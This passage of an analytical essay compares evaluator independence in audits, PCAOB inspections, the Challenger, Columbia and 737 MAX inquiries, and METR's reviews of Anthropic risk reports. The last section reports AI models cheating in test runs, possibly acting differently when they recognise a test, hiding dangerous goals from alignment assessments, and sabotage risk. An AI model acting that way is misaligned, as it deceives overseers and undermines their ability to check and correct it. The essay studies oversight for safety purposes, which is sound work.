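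Compulsory rotation is also hard to judge from the factory study, because factory auditors record a common set of violations, such as missing fire exits. An experienced auditor can look for those immediately in an unfamiliar factory, whereas a company's new auditor first has to learn the client's business.

### Inspecting the auditors

In the United States, a separate body checks auditors' work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the largest audit firms every year and publishes the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies. A serious deficiency means that the auditor approved the accounts or the client's financial controls without enough evidence. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the following rates for the six largest firms, by year of inspection:

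| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Inspectors choose most of the audits because they look risky and only some at random, so these percentages don't describe all audits. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* adds that the results may not be comparable between firms or years, and that a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. The Center represents the audit profession, but both points are fair. An auditor can approve accurate accounts without doing enough work to know they are accurate.

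Clients choose and pay all six firms, so the table can't show whether independent auditors would do better. The lower rates at the four largest firms fit DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with more clients has more to lose from a bad audit. But they could also arise because those firms have more money and staff, or because inspectors may select different kinds of audits at smaller firms.

Deficient audits at the four largest firms fell from 50 out of 255 to 20 out of 256 in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, questions this result in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He calculates that if earlier trends had continued, the rate would have fallen from 20% to between 14% and 17%, not to 8%.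 He estimates the probability of so large a drop occurring by chance at one in 14,000. His calculation doesn't rule out the possibility that inspectors changed which audits they selected.

Kramer suspects that the regulator became more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. Firms see a draft of their inspection report and can ask the board to change it. The 2024 reports all had the same date, but the 2025 reports were dated across two months, and the last was for Ernst & Young, the firm with the biggest improvement. The PCAOB's new chair had worked there. Kramer says it isn't publicly known whether the chair stayed out of decisions about his former firm.

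Other evidence is mixed. The PCAOB also disciplined fewer auditors in 2025, bringing 37 cases, down from 51 the year before, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the number of inspected listed-company audits with at least one problem has risen worldwide since 2022, which does not suggest that auditors everywhere suddenly improved.

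On the other hand, Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The PCAOB also criticised 66% of the audits of brokerage firms that it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). That is evidence against general leniency, though not against special treatment for the largest firms.

Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative. Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would do much to settle whether it is right, but American law keeps the drafts confidential. Audit committees can ask their auditors about the drafts, and he thinks Congress could too.

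The dispute matters for AI because Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body to oversee AI auditors, with the government giving final approval to its standards. Such a body would not depend on developers for its income, but it could still depend on politicians who wanted good news about the industry, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether better inspection results meant better audits. They could judge this more easily if the body published any findings it dropped after a developer objected, along with its reasons for dropping them.

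### Familiarity with the client and knowledge of the work

Across these fields, evaluators' leniency is more closely tied to the client's ability to reward or punish them than to whether they formally belong to the client's organisation. Fleet garages tested their own vehicles strictly, while independent garages were lenient when customers could easily go to a competitor. Within a single auditing firm, findings differed depending on who paid for the audit. An AI evaluator's legal independence may therefore matter less than how much the evaluator would lose by reporting unfavourable results.

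Auditors' familiarity with a factory seems to matter separately from who pays for the audit. In the factory study, returning auditors recorded fewer violations even after allowing for who paid, so changing the source of the money would not necessarily remove the effect of familiarity. All the auditors worked for one firm, and new auditors still recorded more violations than returning ones, which qualifies Moore and colleagues' doubts about replacing the lead audit partner while keeping the same audit firm.

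In the factory audits, more skilled auditors reported more findings, while those who had previous contact with the factory reported fewer. An experienced auditor who is new to the site may combine expertise with independence, though the two are often thought to conflict. For AI, skill at designing tests or spotting a flawed experiment should carry over from one developer to another, so evaluators could rotate without losing it.

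Knowledge of one developer's training methods and internal tools is harder to transfer. Independent evaluators may lose access to it, as the evidence on bond ratings suggests. An evaluation organisation could limit this loss by replacing staff a few at a time and keeping good records, so that newcomers learn the system without inheriting every relationship. None of these studies tested such an arrangement.

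Drug companies' better record on blinding suggests another drawback of separation, since a sponsor with money and experience may run a more careful trial than an independent group can afford. That would favour letting an AI developer run expensive tests while outsiders interpret the results, because the Cochrane review found that the conclusions of company-sponsored trials strayed from the evidence. But the results of those trials were also more favourable, and outsiders who only interpret results can't correct a poor choice of test. They would need a say, before anyone sees the results, in which tests the developer runs and what would count as a failure.

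## Accident investigations at NASA and Boeing

Audit records can show that evaluators were lenient, but they rarely show why. Accident investigators can read memos written before a disaster and question the people who wrote them. Their inquiries into the loss of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner describe organisations that had designated safety staff but still explained away signs of danger.

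The inquiries found three kinds of failure: people judged evidence with bias, superiors overruled sound warnings, and evidence never reached the people who were supposed to judge it. Separating evaluators from developers helps most with biased judgement. It doesn't stop a superior from overruling a warning, and it can make evidence harder for evaluators to get.

### How O-ring damage became acceptable

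The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas escaping through a joint in one of its booster rockets caused the breakup. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup to the first, and neither organisation expected hot gas to touch them.

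According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, a 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the backup ring useless. The Marshall engineer Leon Ray wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief signed two memos asking for a proper seal before the shuttle began to fly, but investigators found no reply.

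| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion of a main ring, 0.053 inches deep | Did not report it at the next top-level flight review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted a calculation that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a test in which a ring sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Hot gas past the main ring and heat damage to a backup ring, on the coldest launch so far | Called the condition undesirable but acceptable |
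| April 1985 | Erosion of 0.171 inches on a main ring that had never sealed | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row |

The original design allowed no O-ring erosion. By 1984 the working standard allowed erosion of less than 0.095 inches, only about 5% above Thiokol's calculated worst case. In April 1985, a nozzle joint suffered nearly two and a half times the latest predicted maximum of 0.070 inches. A different kind of joint later failed on Challenger, but the astronaut Sally Ride, who sat on the Commission, asked why a bad prediction for one joint had not cast doubt on the similar prediction for the other.

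Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, blamed the pressure test that technicians used to check the seal. At low pressure, the putty in the joint could hide a ring that wasn't sealing, so he relied on a stronger test. His explanation was reasonable, but the stronger test also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas, and both NASA and Thiokol knew about the holes. The share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints had risen from 12% to 56% after an earlier increase in test pressure, and it reached 88% after the next one.

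Managers also kept relying on the backup ring. In 1982, Marshall formally concluded that the joint lacked the dependable backup that a programme rule required. NASA waived the rule less than a week before the next launch. A top-level review in 1985 still called the erosion acceptable, partly because of "redundancy", and the problem-tracking system still listed the joint as having a backup five weeks after the accident.

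The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the Commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. Even if each launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would have been a 38% chance of 24 successes in a row. The managers may well have believed what they said, since each step was small and the shuttle kept returning safely. This is close to the gradual process that Moore and colleagues call moral seduction. Mulloy's power to both impose and waive launch constraints also made this easier.

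### The night before the launch

Forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the morning of the launch. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal, a ring at 75°F lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and a ring at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F.

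In the telephone conference that evening, somebody objected that a flight at 75°F had also leaked hot gas. The managers were comparing only flights with damage, and among those the damage had no obvious link with temperature. The Presidential Commission later added the undamaged flights to the comparison. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

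The stronger pressure test might explain some of this, because all four cold launches came after Marshall adopted it for these joints. But among the 15 flights after that change, the four coldest all had damage, and only two of the other 11 did. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest would all be among the six damaged flights only about 1% of the time. The managers made the same kind of mistake as the hypothetical safety team that re-read only its failures. The engineers who opposed the launch hadn't plotted the undamaged flights either, so they couldn't quantify their concerns.

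George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's advice not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Its managers left the call to confer among themselves. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later Thiokol recommended the launch. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching.

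Lund said afterwards that he normally had to prove to Marshall that the booster was ready, but that evening he had felt obliged to prove it would fail. Because the evidence was inconclusive, this reversal of the burden of proof decided the outcome. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, and a veto is much less effective when its holder depends on the organisation that wants to go ahead.

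The senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the dispute, because Marshall's managers considered it settled at their level. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. Hindsight may have influenced his testimony, but he had no chance to consider the dispute before the launch.

### Safety staff who depended on the programme

Nobody invited a safety representative to the telephone conference. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw hardware development. At headquarters, one member of the chief engineer's staff spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

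The safety staff's position within NASA explains only part of the failure. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson Space Center submitted the change that freed Marshall from reporting many safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. Marshall's own quality chief, Wiley Bunn, admitted that his office had the O-ring data but had never put it together. Congress had created an outside body, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, but the Presidential Commission found no sign that the panel had ever looked at the details of the joint. The panel was more independent than Bunn's office, but it had too much of NASA to cover.

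The investigators recommended a safety office with authority across the agency and independence from its programmes. NASA created an office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the head lacked direct authority, and safety offices at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they checked. Congress's General Accounting Office pointed this out in 1990 and recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. Most of the staff who did the checking therefore remained the weakest kind of separate team, despite the independent office at the top.

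Later reviewers repeated the warning. In 1999 an assessment team found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify more risk. In 2002 a task force proposed that every launch should need approval from an independent safety office as well as from NASA and its main contractor, so that the office could stop any flight.

### Columbia and the case for a technical authority

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The damage let hot gas into the wing on re-entry, and seven astronauts died. NASA's rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could harm the shuttle. But foam had come off on most flights, and because the shuttles kept returning with repairable damage, managers came to treat it as a maintenance problem.

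Three months before Columbia's launch, foam from the same part of the tank had struck another shuttle's booster. Managers decided not to classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, the category for problems that had to be resolved before the next launch. They asked for a study instead, and its deadline slipped until after Columbia's flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated foam strikes without enough engineering justification.

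While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which predicted that the foam could have cut through the heat-resistant tiles. They discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated damage. That was true for the small pieces of debris used to develop the model, but this piece of foam was about 400 times larger. They probably would not have questioned the model as closely if it had predicted a shallow scratch.

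The engineers were worried enough to want photographs of Columbia's wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers did not obtain them. The evaluators lacked this evidence because the managers chose not to collect it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the engineers had the right expertise but too little direct contact with the managers.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main remedy was an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements and waivers, Spaceflight Now reported. The board wanted this authority to decide what counted as an anomaly, to be funded by headquarters and to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte told Warwick. Under such a rule, Mulloy could not have waived his own launch constraint, and the shuttle's managers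 could not have relabelled a foam strike. An equivalent rule for AI would stop a developer's product managers from moving a safety threshold after a model had missed it.

### The technical authority after Columbia

NASA gave its chief engineer and head of safety lines of authority outside the programmes. In 2006 both declined to endorse the launch of the shuttle Discovery because they were worried that foam could damage it. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if that happened. Discovery returned safely.

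Unlike the officials who launched Challenger, Griffin knew about the warning he was overruling, because separate evaluators had brought it to him. The flight was safe, but one safe flight isn't enough evidence to judge whether he was right.

The record on Boeing's Starliner capsule is more mixed. Starliner took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024 for a planned visit of eight to 14 days. After thruster problems, the capsule stayed in space for 93 days. Boeing expressed confidence that Starliner could bring the crew home, but NASA sent it back without them, and they later returned in a SpaceX capsule. In this case, NASA did not require its engineers to prove that the spacecraft would fail.

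But NASA's investigators also found hardware failures, gaps in the testing that should have qualified the capsule to fly, and cultural problems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026). Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) adds that they blamed the agency's own leadership as well as the equipment. In a letter quoted in *NASA chief classifies Starliner flight as "Type A" mishap*, the new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, called decision-making and leadership, rather than hardware, the most troubling failure.

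So a technical authority did not prevent poor decisions by senior leaders. "Leadership" is a broad diagnosis, though, and could apply to any of the three failures. NASA also waited until February 2026, about 20 months after the launch, to put the flight in its most serious category of mishap, which includes the two lost shuttles. The category covers costly failures as well as deaths, so the classification alone doesn't show that Starliner came close to a similar disaster. But the delay suggests that NASA can still be slow to acknowledge how serious a failure was.

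The investigation is a partial counterexample to the case for outsiders. NASA set up the team, although news reports call the investigation independent. NASASpaceflight (2026) describes publishing the team's report as part of Isaacman's effort to make the agency more open. He had not been in charge during the flight, which presumably made it easier to publish criticism of the people who were.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

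The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner, but it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 Boeing employees could check and approve work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them. Boeing selected, paid and managed these employees. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such engineers itself, and they reported directly to it.

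The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS as less than catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The US House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result, and none told the FAA. In 2015 another authorised employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design.

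Some FAA officials also lacked important evidence. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA test pilots knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those training officials, although a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. Such deception would be misreporting rather than motivated reasoning.

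The House committee also obtained a survey that Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the authorised employees who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries also found signs of such pressure. This helps explain why people who were supposed to represent the FAA kept quiet, though it doesn't prove that anyone approved something unsafe.

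Moving the work to the FAA would not have solved every problem. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but FAA managers sided with Boeing. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. Although the FAA's staff did not work for Boeing, they accepted a known risk for a limited time, much as NASA had.

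Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, companies may not interfere with them, and manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems. These rules address pressure and missing evidence separately, which makes sense because even an impartial engineer needs to know that a system has changed. In 2024 an expert panel appointed under the law found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference, but managers could still retaliate through salary and layoff decisions.

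The FAA had also taken back the final safety approval of each new MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began sharing this work with Boeing again, and the two now issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This allows a comparison similar to the back-checks in Gujarat. If Boeing's inspectors consistently found fewer faults than the FAA's in similar aircraft, the difference would suggest leniency. The comparison would be imperfect, because Boeing knows whose week it is and could schedule its most troublesome aircraft for its own weeks.

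### Starting from disasters

Investigators choose cases in which something went badly wrong. They can show how a warning got lost, but not how often similar warnings got lost without harm, or how often the same arrangement caught a problem in time. Studying only the failures repeats the error of the Challenger managers who looked only at flights with damaged O-rings. NASA flew 87 shuttle missions between its two shuttle disasters with safety offices that depended on programme money. The FAA had relied on manufacturers' employees for decades before the MAX, and flying became much safer over that period.

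Hindsight adds to the problem, because after an accident the memo that predicted it stands out from all the memos predicting accidents that never happened. Investigators also tend to recommend independence, more staff and better reporting together, so later improvements can't show which change mattered.

The same limits apply to outside investigations of AI incidents. A fairer test would record every objection by a safety officer, whether managers overruled it, and what happened next. That record would include NASA's 2006 dispute over Discovery, although no accident followed and no commission investigated it.

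## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety reports

AI developers have begun to publish risk reports, in which they argue, with evidence, how much danger their models pose. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections of them. These reviews are the closest thing to a direct record of how separating evaluators from developers works in AI, because METR often examined the argument claim by claim and described what Anthropic changed in response.

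METR accepted Anthropic's estimate of the risk all five times, although it had objections each time. METR may have been lenient, but an impartial reviewer would also have agreed all five times if the models did pose little risk. The record covers only one reviewer and one developer, Anthropic invited METR to do the reviews, and there is no matching set of unreviewed reports for comparison.

| Review | Anthropic's estimate of the risk | METR's main objection | What changed | Did METR accept the estimate? |
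|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, pilot report | Very low but not negligible | The model's written reasoning is less reassuring than Anthropic thinks | METR's list of issues fell from 23 to 12 | Yes |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Tests may miss misbehaviour, and a staff survey is weak evidence | METR dropped eight issues | Yes |
| May 2026, automated research | Very low | The survey can't support the conclusion | METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result | Yes, on other evidence |
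| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Low | Doubts about the method | Minor changes to the review itself | Yes |
| 5 November 2026, automated research | Low | The models may already have crossed a warning threshold | Anthropic promised its own analysis | Yes |

### Two reviews of the pilot report

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first risk report, concluded that its model Claude Opus 4 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that help cause a later catastrophe. The report argued that Opus 4 was too unreliable for long, complex tasks, could not dependably hide its reasoning while attempting them, and probably had no stable dangerous goals.

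Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and the outside reviewer METR both reviewed the report. According to Bowman and colleagues, both reviews endorsed the risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The internal team therefore reached a broadly similar verdict to METR's, although it worked for the company whose models it was judging.

METR's verdict was not independent of Anthropic's internal review, because METR received a draft of that review soon after starting work. It could build on the internal reviewers' doubts or be reassured by their agreement. Anthropic also shared its internal reviews with METR for the next two reviews. A better comparison would keep each group from seeing the other's findings until both had finished.

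METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the exchange in which METR's own contribution is easiest to trace. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions on which METR's judgement would depend. One concerned the model's written reasoning, which developers read for signs of bad intent. This reasoning is less informative if training has put pressure on it, for example by penalising what the model writes there. Anthropic first answered that this pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

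Anthropic presumably could have looked into this at any time, but it accepted a convenient answer until METR asked for the details. Motivated reasoning could explain that, but so could an ordinary oversight. Either way, METR's question led to the correction of a factual claim on which the argument depended. It may also have affected what Anthropic did next, since Bowman and colleagues say the exercise supported changes to training meant to make its models' reasoning easier to monitor.

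METR had less success checking other answers. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies, a sensible way to catch misreporting, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into successive models.

An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new, so at least a dozen of the original objections were gone. The main remaining objection was again about the model's written reasoning, where METR found the lack of warning signs less reassuring than Anthropic did. This slightly lowered METR's confidence, but it still judged the risk to be low because of experience with earlier models and Opus 4's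 limited abilities.

### Objections that rewriting could fix

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covers a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again claimed that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR received a draft on 11 February, sent back a draft review on 25 February and got a revised report on 3 March. The revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones.

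METR found two significant issues with Anthropic's report. The central argument treated a single stage of training as the main source of dangerous goals, though other stages might produce them too, and the report didn't say clearly enough which abilities a model would need for sabotage. Anthropic satisfied METR on both within a week of seeing its draft review, presumably by explaining more rather than by running new experiments.

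METR's two main objections were harder to fix. The first concerned the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests and other checks for dangerous goals or behaviour. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and METR wanted a deeper analysis of how far this had affected the results. METR also knew of some fairly mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. In its own tests, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which its predecessor did, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

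The second objection was that the report offered little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and METR did not trust the survey to catch worrying new abilities.

These objections left METR "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding dangerous goals from the assessment, which was one of the four claims supporting Anthropic's argument. METR still agreed with the overall conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

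Much of METR's shift towards Anthropic's position came from private correspondence, in which METR asked more than two dozen questions. It downgraded one significant issue after Anthropic shared more results from a scan of its training tasks, even though the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. It dropped two minor objections after explanations that don't appear in the public report, so readers can't judge whether it was right to drop them.

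In one reply, Anthropic disclosed flaws in a test on which Opus 4.6 had seemed worryingly good at completing suspicious side tasks, and said the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability but, unlike a reviewer looking only for reassurance, also became slightly more inclined to suspect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

Still, the process can produce bias even when everyone in it is fair. Anthropic had good reason to answer METR's objections but no reason to challenge the claims METR had accepted. METR describes its updates as "mostly subtractive". Like the hypothetical safety team that re-read only its failures, a reviewer and developer who re-examine only the objections will mostly shorten the list of objections, even if every deletion is correct. To offset this bias, a reviewer could also recheck a random sample of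 the claims it had accepted.

### The survey with a missing answer

Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 relied even more on the staff survey. One section argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of Anthropic's tests for this ability had become too easy to be informative, so the section relied mainly on asking the 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The report stated that none of them believed it could.

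METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found several problems with the survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%, so the result would have been the same whether they all thought the chance was 40% or 1%.

The survey's wording may also have nudged employees towards a low answer. Employees read in the survey that Anthropic would use it to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and the table with the crucial question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was already sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their own work, because of its earlier experiments with software developers.

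Five employees had originally given more worrying answers. Three thought it likely that the model could become such a replacement within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic asked these five to clarify, and reported that they either had been forecasting an easier or different threshold or had lowered their opinion of the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation than in a survey, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it was shown.

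Selective checking would distort the result even without any pressure. Some of the other 11 employees may have misread the question in the opposite direction, and Anthropic had no follow-up that would have revealed those mistakes. As in the invented example of the 1,000 trials, the checking could move the count in only one direction, and it reduced the number of worried employees from five to zero.

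The reported figure of zero was also wrong. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" because the original reply "was clearly answering something different". METR's summary of the review says that Anthropic miscounted a missing response as a negative one, which METR graded as a significant issue. An accurate report would have said that 15 employees put the chance below 50%, some of them only after a follow-up, and that one gave no direct answer.

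This looks more like explaining away than misreporting, since Anthropic itself told METR about the missing answer. Its staff had a plausible reason to set the original reply aside, but they probably would not have looked for a reason if the reply had been reassuring.

METR had repeated the same error two months earlier. Its March review said that "0 of 16" somewhat overstated the result, but also that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. METR learned otherwise only when it examined the survey itself, with the list of questions and details of the follow-up. Its separation from Anthropic had hardly changed in those two months, so it probably found the error because it had better evidence.

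METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question. Ruling out *full* automation of research did not rule out the danger, because AI that ran all the experiments could speed up progress enormously even if people still chose what to research.

METR's review found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because there were no credible reports of the model automating any important field after months of public use.

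If people would probably have noticed that a model had some ability, the absence of reports is some evidence that it doesn't, though not proof. Say a reviewer starts with a 20% estimate that a model can automate some field of research. Hearing nothing for a few months lowers the estimate to about 6% if the ability had a 75% chance of coming to light in that time, but only to about 16% if it had a 25% chance.

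This evidence existed only because Anthropic had already released the model. A reviewer advising on whether to release it would have had an argument that METR considered inadequate and, perhaps, METR's tests.

METR's grading scale also makes its verdict look milder than it was. METR calls an issue "critical" only if it makes METR significantly disagree with the conclusion. METR accepted the conclusion for other reasons, so it graded none of the flaws as critical, though it says it might have used that grade without the outside evidence. A reader who skims the review for critical issues could therefore miss that the argument had failed.

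METR took care to keep the mistake in the survey result on record. It published one review of the report as it stood and another that assumed Anthropic would correct the result, and it told readers to rely on the first.

### The August 2026 report

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the site ai.rud.is, notes that in its next Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

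METR reviewed these two parts of the report in very different depth. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review of the misalignment part "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

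According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR spent 11 weeks investigating for its review of the automated research section of Anthropic's risk report, using internal data and interviews with staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

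This may be the most consequential disagreement in the five reviews because it concerns a threshold, and a company writes thresholds into its policy so that crossing one will have consequences. METR's earlier objections were mostly about how well Anthropic had argued for its conclusions. The deeper review produced the more serious objection, which would make sense if access matters, but the two reviews covered different subjects.

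In August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR gave its own estimates in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reported that METR found scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

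The two statements are compatible. Anthropic estimated how much AI sped up its research, while METR measured how quickly the results improved, using data that ran about three months longer. Six weeks before the study appeared, METR (2026) had considered the same question ahead of the release of Claude Opus 5.5, when it had only ten working days to test the model's capabilities. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the document Anthropic published with Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The later estimate is consistent with that figure but much more precise.

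Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought, based on her colleagues' study, that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, responded to the study by saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said the company would soon publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy, but did not say whether it had crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

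Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among its policy changes since the previous report. Companies can have good reasons to redefine a threshold as they learn more, but redefining one is also among the easiest ways to explain away a result. A reviewer should ideally judge the models against both the old and new definitions.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so it is less likely that they merely found what they were looking for. It is less clear that the finding was unwelcome to them, since METR raises money partly to track this danger.

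METR may also have been less strict with evidence that pointed the other way. In May it doubted that Anthropic's employees could judge AI's effect on their own work. In November it reported that employees who used the company's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, a figure from informal polls and interviews. METR also had benchmark scores to rely on and may have given the polls little weight. A fair test is whether METR would have treated the polls the same way if employees had reported almost no benefit.

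### Problems missing from the reports

For 11 months, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms that Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. The August report disclosed this, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). Anthropic later searched the roughly 133 million conversations that had passed through these platforms and found 1,197 suspicious transcripts but no clear malicious use. In its February report, Anthropic had not considered the platforms as a source of risk.

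Anthropic found this gap itself. METR was unlikely to find it, because it had reviewed only the February report's section on automated research and says it lacks expertise in biological weapons. Even a reviewer who tests every step of an argument may learn nothing about a part of the company that the argument leaves out.

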